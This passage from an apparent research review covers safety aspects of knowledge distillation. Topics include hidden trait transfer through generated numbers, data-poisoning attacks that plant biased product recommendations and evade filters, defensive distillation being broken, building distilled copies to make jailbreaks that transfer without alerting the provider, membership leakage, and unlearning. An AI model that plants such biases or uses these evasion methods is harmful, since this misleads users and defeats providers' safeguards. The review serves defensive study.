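Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Training on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and resetting the student's activations along its own learned vector removed more than half of the preference.

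Steering vectors also help predict which traits will pass to a student. Across 16 animals, the preferences that a steering vector could induce directly were mostly the same ones that students acquired from numbers (correlation 0.75). Neither method produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

Blank and colleagues accept that a steering vector does not explain everything, and Dubiński and colleagues found clearer exceptions. They optimised a vector directly on letter counting, and it reached 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for their best student. On texts where the right answer was between 11 and 15, higher than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model was never right. The student had therefore learned something more general than a single vector could provide. Steering vectors seem to explain simple preferences well but skills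 only partly.

### How fragile is the effect?

Much of this research uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter alongside them. The adapter's rank limits how many independent changes it can make to each layer. Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

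Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, went further and argued that the whole effect depends on LoRA. In their experiments, medium LoRA ranks transferred a preference best, and training all the weights did not transfer it. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% without it.

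*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) has since corrected the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the most transfer. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. But with 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced a strong preference. Plain gradient descent transferred the preference too, given 100,000 different sequences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also found that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimiser was necessary when the teacher was steered with a vector instead of a prompt.

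Repeating a small dataset had less effect than adding new sequences. High-rank students trained for 40 passes over 10,000 sequences acquired less of the preference than those trained for two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a few examples, but that when there are many, learning the bias that produced them is simpler.

The effect therefore depends on training settings, but a developer can't assume that large-scale training avoids it. For each setting, Feng and colleagues reported the result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to the result of an ordinary training run.

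### Does it cross between models?

Most attempts to pass a trait to a different base model have failed or had only a weak effect. Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. When Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron on answers from their letter-counting Qwen teacher, it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Nemotron could learn the task, since training on it directly raised its score to 80.9%. Blank and colleagues suggest that traits transfer poorly between models because a vector for a trait helps a model predict the numbers it generates when it has that trait, but is much less reliable for predicting another model's numbers.

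There are exceptions. Feng and colleagues got weak transfer between different base models, as did Schrodi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues describe such transfer as much weaker than transfer within one model. Mansurov and colleagues' ARC-Challenge result also involved two sizes of Qwen3, which cannot have started with identical weights.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that works whichever models produce and learn from the data. A teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to hint at that preference. However, Feng and colleagues note that later researchers found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and AI judges could often identify. These traces probably explain how the preference passes between different models, since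 a model can learn from the meaning of the answers without sharing any weights with the teacher.

### When the bias is visible

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* describes a cruder attack that doesn't depend on hidden signals. The attacker adds a few biased examples to the teacher's fine-tuning data, perhaps by posing as one of the contractors who write such data. In one case, the poisoned model summarises a product review and ends by recommending an invented shop, an advertisement that anyone reading the answer can see.

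When 25 poisoned examples made up 0.25% of the teacher's fine-tuning data, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time on the targeted task, and its student did so 76.9% of the time. In the number experiments, by contrast, students generally end up with a weaker version of the trait than their teacher. A second version of the attack aimed to spread the bias to many tasks. On tasks outside the distillation data, the student showed the bias about 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher. At the top of that range, the teacher can have shown the bias at most about 3% of the time, so someone testing only the teacher could easily miss it.

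This attacker doesn't need to know which models the developer will use, because the student learns to give biased answers on the targeted task by training on biased answers. A developer could in principle find and delete those answers, which is impossible when the data are only numbers.

### Which defences work?

Filtering by content has performed poorly. Gisler and colleagues tested it on text instead of numbers. Copies of GPT-4.1 nano that each favored a particular animal paraphrased neutral sentences, and an AI judge kept only the paraphrases it rated almost perfectly faithful. A keyword filter then removed anything related to the animal. A second judge would have rejected only about 2% of what remained. Students of the teacher that favored dolphins still chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants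 and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

The content of the sentences hardly mattered. When the dolphin-loving teacher faithfully paraphrased insults about dolphins, its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so the word "dolphin" alone does not explain the increase.

Filters have also failed against biases that are visible in the text. In the cascading-bias study, the biased answers got past bias detectors, AI judges and perplexity filters, which flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. Draganov and colleagues' attack still worked against 11 defences that inspect or alter the data.

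A better filter might use the preference gap to remove sequences that the biased prompt makes much more likely. Liu and colleagues' results for the sorted groups indicate that this could help in Qwen, but the developer would have to know which trait to look for.

Rewriting the data can stop a trait from passing on if the hidden signal depends on exact wording. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers in each answer, or paraphrasing the data, destroys the signal. But Gisler and colleagues' experiment shows that the paraphrasing model must itself be free of the trait. Paraphrasing by another model also did not stop Draganov and colleagues' attack, which is expected if that attack works through meaning.

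Choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's is the defence that has worked best so far against signals without meaning. It may be inconvenient, because developers often distil within one model family, and it does not protect against biases that a reader could recognise.

A developer can also intervene during training. Liu and colleagues estimated how far a student had drifted towards a trait and penalised it for drifting too far. In students of a malicious teacher that had written only numbers, the penalty cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. This defence also requires knowing the trait in advance.

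A more general method, liminal training, penalises the student for departing from the original model and gradually relaxes the penalty. Its inventors reported that it worked in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, it reduced the student's accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%, because the student caught up as the penalty relaxed. Feng and colleagues found that penalties for moving away from the original weights can even strengthen transfer. When they trained a high-rank student on 10,000 sequences, it barely acquired a preference without a penalty but acquired it strongly with a suitable one. A strong enough penalty would presumably prevent any change, including the learning the developer wants.

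Whether data is harmless can depend on training choices, so a developer should test the finished student as well as the data. Feng and colleagues recommend testing with everyday requests in addition to direct questions. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

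## Does distillation make a model harder to fool with altered inputs?

Ordinary distillation gives a student little or no protection against inputs altered to fool it. In 2016, two researchers showed that a defence based on distillation, which had seemed promising for a few months, had mostly disabled the attacks used to test it. A student can become more robust if its teacher is robust, but nearly all the evidence comes from small image classifiers. Attackers can also use distillation to copy a model and practise on the copy before attacking the original.

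### Defensive distillation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. To make one from an image, an attacker usually computes a gradient, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the model's output, and alters the pixels that matter most. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence called defensive distillation. Its teacher and student are the same size, because the aim is robustness rather than a smaller model. It has four steps:

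1. Train a network on the correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, still at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The researchers tested this with an attack that changes up to 112 pixels per image by a large amount. At temperature 100, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 points. Gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which the researchers took as a sign that the network had become smoother, meaning that small changes to an image no longer affected it much. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive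 Distillation* that the defence also stopped a second attack, the fast gradient sign method.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) broke the defence the same month with small changes to the first attack. The main change was to divide the logits by the training temperature before computing gradients. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of digits and altered about 36 pixels in each. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and altered 45 pixels, although this comparison is a little unfair because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

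### How the gradients vanished

At temperature 100, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large to give confident answers. The logits stay that large when the temperature goes back to 1. Carlini and Wagner checked this by adding up the absolute values of the logits for each image. The total averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

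Suppose a network has to decide only between 7 and 1, and the image shows a 7:

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Distilled network, logits divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of "7" over "1" in the logits | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Change in the lead per altered pixel | −1 | −100 | −1 |
| Altered pixels needed for a tie | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of "1" | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.0067 |
| Gradient of that probability | 0.0066 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶ | 0.0066 |

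The lead is 100 times as large in the distilled network, but each altered pixel also reduces it by 100 times as much. Altering five pixels is therefore still enough to reach the decision boundary, where the answer flips. The attack fails only because the gradient is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and it can't be used to find which pixels to alter. Anyone who has the network can restore the gradient by dividing the logits by 100.

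Vanishing gradients don't explain every failed attack, because the fast gradient sign method still failed after the logits were divided. Carlini and Wagner could not say why. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they introduced three stronger attacks that compare the logits directly, and these fooled distilled networks on every test image. By one measure, though, the average alteration had to be about 25% larger for a distilled network than for an ordinary one on digits, and about 80% larger on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature, which had seemed effective, did not increase the size of the alteration needed (correlation −0.05).

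### Attackers who know the defence

The 0.45% figure correctly measured how one existing attack performed against a network with very large logits. It was weak evidence of how hard the network was to fool, because nobody had yet tried an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes method in response. Testing a defence only against attackers who ignore it does not show how well it works, and the same applies to methods meant to prevent copying.

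Carlini and Wagner advise designers of a defence to find out why an attack on it fails, since the reason may be superficial. They also recommend aiming a strong attack directly at the defended model, and separately testing it with adversarial examples made on an undefended model, which requires no gradients from the defended one. In their experiment, examples that fooled an ordinary network by a wide enough margin also fooled the distilled network nearly 100% of the time. The margin had to be about twice as wide as the one needed to fool a second ordinary network. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade their defence and proposed a variant.

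### Text classifiers and BERT

Defensive distillation protected text models even less. In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) tested it on small networks that sort news articles by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Their attack, which deletes, inserts or replaces words, succeeded 96% to 98% of the time with the defence and about 98% without it. It typically needed to change only two words in a news article. The attack uses gradients mainly to decide which word to change first, so it probably works without good ones. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 88.5% to between 78% and 82.5%.

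Ordinary distillation seems to leave a student slightly easier to fool than its teacher. In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and several compressed versions on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked the models with TextFooler, a program that swaps words until the model's answer changes. The attack cut BERT's accuracy from about 84% to 8.1%. Two distilled models, DistilBERT and TinyBERT, scored 5.9% and 6.7% under attack. A model of the same size trained without a teacher scored 4.4%, so distillation recovered some of the robustness lost by shrinking the model. Even so, all of these models, including BERT, got more than 90% of the examples wrong under attack.

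One compressed model, BERT with its weights rounded to 8 bits after training, did much better, with 40.2% accuracy under attack. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rounding acts as regularisation, which reduces overfitting. It may also hide the small changes in probability that guide TextFooler's search, in which case the model would only appear robust, as happened with defensive distillation. They used TextFooler unmodified, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

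Inputs can also mislead a model without being designed to attack that particular model. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021), Du, Mukherjee and colleagues used HANS, a test set for detecting models that rely on shortcuts such as counting shared words. Such a model might decide that "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". DistilBERT was 1.9 points less accurate than BERT on ordinary sentences, but 8.6 points less accurate on HANS (51.2% against 59.8%), where guessing would give 50%.

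Most of this loss in robustness seems to come from the models' smaller size. Du and colleagues attribute part of it to distillation itself, but their controls make that doubtful. Two models of DistilBERT's size that had no teacher scored 51.6% and 52.2% on HANS, nearly the same as DistilBERT. Averaged over three tasks, on a scale where 1 means as robust as BERT and higher is worse, the two distilled models both scored 1.16, and the controls scored 1.16 and 1.13.

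These results are old and come from models that do a single task. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a current chat model and its student, with a control trained without a teacher and an attack designed for each model. The closest evidence is Huawei's jailbreak tests on the students of DeepSeek's R1, which gave mixed results.

### Learning from a robust teacher

The methods that do improve robustness start with a robust teacher. Developers usually make one by adversarial training, which attacks the network with altered images throughout training and teaches it to classify them correctly. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) compared students of such a teacher with students of an ordinary one on CIFAR-10. They attacked each network by altering the images in 20 small steps, using that network's own gradients.

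The ordinary teacher and its students got every attacked image wrong. The robust teacher got 44.46% right, and a much smaller student trained only on its probabilities for unaltered images got 38.21%. In adversarially robust distillation, the student receives an image altered to fool it and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the original. A student trained this way got 50.22% right, more than its teacher. Goldblum and colleagues also report that the method beats adversarial training of the same small network without a teacher, so the teacher does contribute to the student's robustness.

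The main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images. The ordinary teacher scored 94.75% and the robust one 76.54%. Generating new attacks for every batch of images also slows training. When distillation used unaltered images, some robust teachers passed on very little of their robustness. One larger teacher classified 45.75% of attacked images correctly, but its student classified only 5.46% correctly. Robust distillation helped with such teachers too, but later work found that a more robust teacher can still produce a less robust student.

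Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to training images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 copies of each of several designs, using six methods. All 60 copies of a small network, MobileNet-V2, got the same 8,979 training images wrong, compared with 1,559 for a much larger design. The harm comes from a teacher that is confident about images its student can't learn. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 50–50, a student that can't tell them apart already matches the teacher, so training doesn't change it. If the probabilities are 99–1, training keeps pushing the student towards an answer it can't learn robustly, so it memorises noise in the image, which makes it easier to fool. Lee and Chung proved this for a simplified two-layer network and found the same pattern in real image classifiers. They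 recommend choosing a teacher that is unsure about the images its student can't learn.

*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refines the method and reports further gains on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies the method to certified robustness, which aims to prove that no small alteration can change the answer. For language models, the jailbreak defence *Adversarial Self-Distillation* has a similar structure, with a disguised request in place of the altered image. But gains on images are weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the image methods only have to cover small changes to pixels, while an attacker can rewrite a prompt in any number of ways.

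### Practising on a copy

An attacker who can only query a model cannot see its gradients, but can use those of a distilled copy instead. Inputs that fool the copy may also fool the original. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* on four text classifiers they had built from BERT to stand in for commercial services. They trained a copy on each classifier's answers, used the copy's gradients to find the most influential words, and put typing errors in those words. The table shows how often the altered texts fooled the original. In the first and third columns, the number of queries used to train the copy equals the number of examples in the original's training set.

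| Classifier | Using the copy's gradients | The same, with five times the queries | Best attack without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 48.6% | 47.3% | 27.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 35.5% | 43.3% | 18.5% |
| News topics | 47.5% | 53.6% | 25.6% |
| Blog topics | 64.9% | 76.5% | 52.9% |

At Google's prices, the smaller number of queries would have cost between $7 and $520. Gradients clearly helped, but He and colleagues also ran the gradient-free attacks on the copy. They did not try a model that had never seen the original's answers, so the table doesn't show how much the copying contributed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, take the result to suggest that fundamental characteristics of a model pass to its copy. But the copy and the original both began as the same public BERT, so they may have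 shared many weaknesses from the start. When one was built from the large version of BERT and the other from the smaller one, attacks on news topics succeeded 37% to 43% of the time, compared with 48% to 59% when both used the same version.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compare attacks made before and after distillation, which gives better evidence that copying helps. They first ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts, by checking how often both place the same prompts close together. When two models had very similar representations, a prompt that strongly jailbroke one tended to work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses.

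Angell and colleagues then used distillation to make models more similar. They trained each of three students on 52,000 harmless answers from a target model in another family, and on its own refusals, which preserved its safeguards. With Gemma-2-27B as the target and Qwen2.5-14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the target, including new ones optimised on the student's weights. The study did not train a student on a different model's answers for comparison, so part of the effect might have come from training on any good set of answers.

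This attacker never sends the target a harmful request while making the copy, so a provider watching for such requests would not notice. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards outside the model, such as a separate classifier that checks its inputs and outputs. That would help against jailbreaks that work only on the model, but the classifier also needs testing against adaptive attackers. The models that He and colleagues copied were themselves text classifiers, and 22% to 51% of the altered texts fooled them even when they returned only a label, without probabilities.

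## Does distillation remove memorised text and unwanted knowledge?

A distilled student usually repeats much less training text word for word than its teacher does. It may still reveal whether a particular record was in the teacher's training data, even if the student never saw that record. Distillation can also help a developer remove knowledge on purpose, because knowledge becomes much harder to restore if the developer first trains a model to suppress it and then distils that model into a new student. All of this evidence comes from testing particular attacks, whereas differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what any attack can learn, though it usually reduces the model's quality.

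### Two ways to leak

A model has memorised a passage if, given the opening, it reproduces the rest word for word. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. Although the attacker already has the record, membership can reveal sensitive information, such as a diagnosis if the model was trained on a cancer clinic's files.

A membership attack gives each record a score. Researchers usually summarise the results with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Researchers also report the share of members an attack finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of non-members. If that share is 40%, an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members flags 400 records correctly and 10 wrongly.

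### How a student reveals data it never saw

Some developers have treated distillation as a privacy barrier, because the student trains only on the teacher's answers to inputs outside the private data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that information about the private data can still leak. A private record slightly changes the teacher's answers to similar inputs, and the student trains on those answers. In one example, an attack used only predictions for ten other images to determine whether a photo of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, and it was correct 73% of the time. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher's predictions for them more bird-like.

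For the main attack, the researchers trained many imitation models, half with a given record and half without, and put each through the whole distillation process. They then checked which half the real student resembled more. They tested image classifiers, a small language model, and classifiers of shopping and hospital records. On average the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers, but some records gained almost no protection. For 5% of records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on images, 5 on shopping records and 4 on hospital records. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed people. Near-copies of a private record in the student's data increased the leak.

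### Six methods for language models

In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models. They split 11,000 instructions and answers in half, trained each teacher on one half and distilled it on the other. The teachers came from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 families and had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then used seven attacks to try to identify the teacher's training data from the student.

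| Method | Student trains on | Loss | Membership leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD | Fixed dataset | KL | Among the three highest |
| SeqKD | Teacher's text | KL | Among the three highest, and worst when false accusations must be rare |
| ImitKD | Its own text | KL | Highest, with an AUC of up to 0.83 |
| GKD | Fixed dataset | Mix of KL and reverse KL | Lowest reported, 0.64 |
| MiniLLM | Fixed dataset and its own text | Reverse KL | Lower |
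| DistiLLM | The same, in changing proportions | Variant of reverse KL | Lower |

Every distillation method leaked some information. When Zhang and colleagues varied one component at a time, reverse KL reduced the leakage, while training on text written by the student increased it. For one OPT student, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.83 as the share of student-written text increased from 0% to 100%.

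They report that the best attack's AUC on the largest GPT-2 student averaged 69% of its AUC on the teacher, which understates the protection. The AUCs were about 0.68 and 0.98, and guessing gives 0.5, so the attack kept only a little over a third of its advantage over guessing. With 5% of non-members wrongly flagged as members, the attacks found 61% of members in the GPT-2 teacher on average, but only 7.4% in its largest student. Smaller students leaked even less, but quality also fell, from 86% of the teacher's in the largest GPT-2 student to 78% in the smallest.

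Among passages the teacher had at least partly memorised, the student reproduced exactly as many tokens as the teacher in 11.35% of cases. The test counted only up to 32 tokens, so the student did not necessarily know these passages in full. Students reproduced the most text in classification and in questions about a supplied passage, but membership inference worked worst on these tasks and on summarisation, with an AUC below 0.60. It worked best on creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, with an AUC near 0.90.

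Zhang and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that memorisation and membership are separate risks. But part of the contrast may arise because a model can often work out the answer to a classification task, or to a question about a passage in the prompt, without having memorised it. Running the same test on a student trained without the teacher would have shown how often this happens.

### How much students memorise

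In the Meta study *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web passages. They trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same passages, one directly, as a control, and one by logit distillation. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 50 tokens of it, produced the next 50 exactly. They repeated the experiment with other data and model families.

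| Models and data | Teacher | Small model trained directly | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web pages | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, synthetic text | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, web pages | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen3, web pages | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

Distillation cut memorisation by more than half in every row, and the students also predicted unseen text slightly better than the directly trained models. In an early pretraining experiment, the student memorised 0.06% of passages, compared with 0.27% for the directly trained model. Unlike in the previous study, the student and teacher trained on the same data, so these figures apply to a developer who compresses a model using the original data. They don't show how well distillation on other data hides private text.

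Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the difference in loss functions. Ordinary training pushes a model to give the exact next word a high probability even where the text is unpredictable, and a small model can do that only by memorising. A student that can't match its teacher's certainty can learn a flatter distribution instead. This explanation fits their measurements on 696 passages that the teacher and the directly trained model had memorised but the student had not. The predictions of the student and the directly trained model were both quite uncertain overall, and equally so, but the directly trained model still gave the exact words a high probability and the student did not.

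Raising the distillation temperature reduced memorisation further. Jagielski and colleagues had found the opposite for membership inference, where lower temperatures leaked slightly less. The studies used different models and data, but a developer shouldn't assume that one setting reduces both risks.

The passages that remained were mostly easy to memorise, meaning repetitive, predictable text that compresses well. The teacher and the directly trained model had both memorised 676 of the 706 passages that the Pythia student memorised. The teacher had memorised another 1,955 passages that the directly trained model had not, and the student memorised only 18 of them. Results for other model families were less reassuring. Passages memorised by the teacher but not by the directly trained model made up 27% of what the Qwen3 student memorised, compared with under 3% for Pythia.

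Easily memorised passages can also be identified in advance. A simple classifier that used compressibility and the teacher's perplexity found every memorised passage in its test sets. At its false-positive rate there, it would also flag about 2,000 harmless passages in the full million, which a developer could easily do without. When the researchers removed the 706 passages and distilled again, the new student memorised only four.

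### Does text leak more than probabilities?

Training on the teacher's text seems to leak somewhat more than training on its probabilities. Borkar and colleagues had the Pythia teacher continue the first 50 tokens of every training passage and trained another student on the results. It memorised 0.07% of the million passages, the same share as the logit-distilled student, but these included 50 that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for the logit-distilled student. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on OPT, attacks with a 1% false-positive rate found 67% more members in students trained on text than in other students.

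Both teams' results make sense if the teacher sometimes reproduces its training data, because the student is then trained on that data too. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) makes the same argument about developers who train on a competitor's outputs. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that training on the teacher's probabilities can also pass on memorised facts that were left out of the student's own data. It found this in small models and in one language model trained on synthetic data.

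*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found that distillation on text increases memorisation in machine translation. It compared students trained on a teacher's translations with models of the same size trained on the original translations. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations exactly. Among the translations they reproduced, the share they could complete from at most three-quarters of the source sentence was 57% higher. One model, given a Polish phrase for "representation of Trinidad and Tobago", added "national football team", although the phrase didn't mention football.

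The small rise in exact matches may mean that the students translated better, since an exact match can also be a correct translation. That doesn't explain the 57%, because a correct translation wouldn't include words missing from the input. It is unclear why the result differs from Meta's, though translation has fewer acceptable outputs than open-ended text, and the training runs were very different. Dankers and Raunak reduced the problem by first briefly fine-tuning the teacher on high-quality examples. This cut the students' completions from partial sentences by 24% on average, but the result varied by about as much between language pairs.

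### Private answers in on-policy distillation

Some newer forms of on-policy distillation show the teacher a reference answer that the student never sees. For example, a hospital could give the teacher doctors' confidential notes on a case and give the student only the case description. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested in *Leaky Students* whether the student still reveals which records the teacher used. They trained five students, each with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, separately on mathematics, medical questions and programming, which gave them 15 models to attack.

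Older attacks check whether the model finds the reference answer unusually likely, and they did little better than guessing, because the student never trains to reproduce that answer. The new attack instead works in three steps:

1. Ask the student for eight new answers, with the candidate record in the prompt.
2. For each token, compare the student's log-probability with the highest one from eight reference models trained without the record.
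3. Average the differences, counting those in the student's favour fully and the others only slightly.

In one mathematics model, the student beat all the reference models on only 7% of tokens, which helps explain why a plain average misses the signal. The attack's AUC averaged 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best older attack on each model. It identified 21% to 74% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. A version that used only the student's text, without probabilities, had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.85.

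These figures are much higher than those for students that trained only on other data, because here the private records guided the student's training. The attacker has to know a lot, including the full record, the base model, the teacher and the training settings. The attacker also needs similar data for the reference models, although a different mathematics dataset still gave AUCs between 0.72 and 0.88.

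### Removing knowledge on purpose

A developer may want to remove a whole area of knowledge from a model, such as how to make biological weapons. Ordinary unlearning fine-tunes the model until it does badly on that material. This takes little compute but is superficial, since a few steps of further fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one makes the removal last.

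They first showed that training a model to behave correctly is not enough to remove unwanted knowledge. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the oracle in the same way.

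The relearning test fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and used the result from the rate that restored the most Korean. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean quickly, while the model that started from random weights regained it about as slowly as the oracle. Since all three had behaved alike before the test, the difference had to be in their weights. Fine-tuning can suppress a model's Korean while leaving most of the underlying ability in place, but a student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, which contain almost no Korean. This fits the earlier finding that hidden traits seldom pass between models with different starting weights.

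Nobody has an oracle in practice, so Lee and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialised student. They tested this on Korean and on arithmetic, where they aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The students relearned what had been removed much more slowly than their unlearned teachers did, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was smaller when the unlearning had gone badly. The weakest arithmetic teacher scored 62% on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best teacher.

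### Trading compute for robustness

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To save compute, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model only partly and then repaired it by distillation from the undamaged version. They called this method UNDO. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α at 0, nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1, the student starts from scratch. With α at 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added.

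More damage made relearning slower, but repairing the model then took more compute. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may matter more than the saving in compute because nobody can reliably label all of the data. UNDO still takes a lot of compute if unlearning is the only goal, so it suits a developer who already plans to distil.

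The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. UNDO slowed relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team attributes the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This is plausible, but would need to be confirmed with a longer run. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports slower relearning on WMDP, without any distillation.

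*DUET* (2026) used distillation against a simpler attack, an adversarial prompt. Its teacher was a model prompted to withhold certain knowledge. The withholding prompt cut the teacher's score on that material from 40.0 to 4.5, but the adversarial prompt brought it back to 37.6. When a student distilled from the prompted teacher faced the same attack, its score stayed low, since it had no prompt to override. This result doesn't show whether the student would resist fine-tuning.

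### What a formal guarantee adds

A measured reduction shows how well known attacks worked on particular models, and a better attack can overturn it, as the on-policy results did. Differential privacy limits every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

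The smaller ε and δ are, the less any single record can affect the result. The developer achieves this by limiting how much each record can change the weights in a training step and then adding random noise.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε. If δ is negligible and an attack may mislabel 1% of non-members as members, it can correctly identify at most 7.4% of members when ε is 2. When ε is 8, that limit rises to 99.97%.

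Lu and colleagues trained students with an ε of about 8, using LoRA adapters. The table compares these students with ones trained in the ordinary way. Gains are in percentage points over the model before distillation.

| Training | Mathematics: gain, AUC | Medicine: gain, AUC | Programming: gain, AUC |
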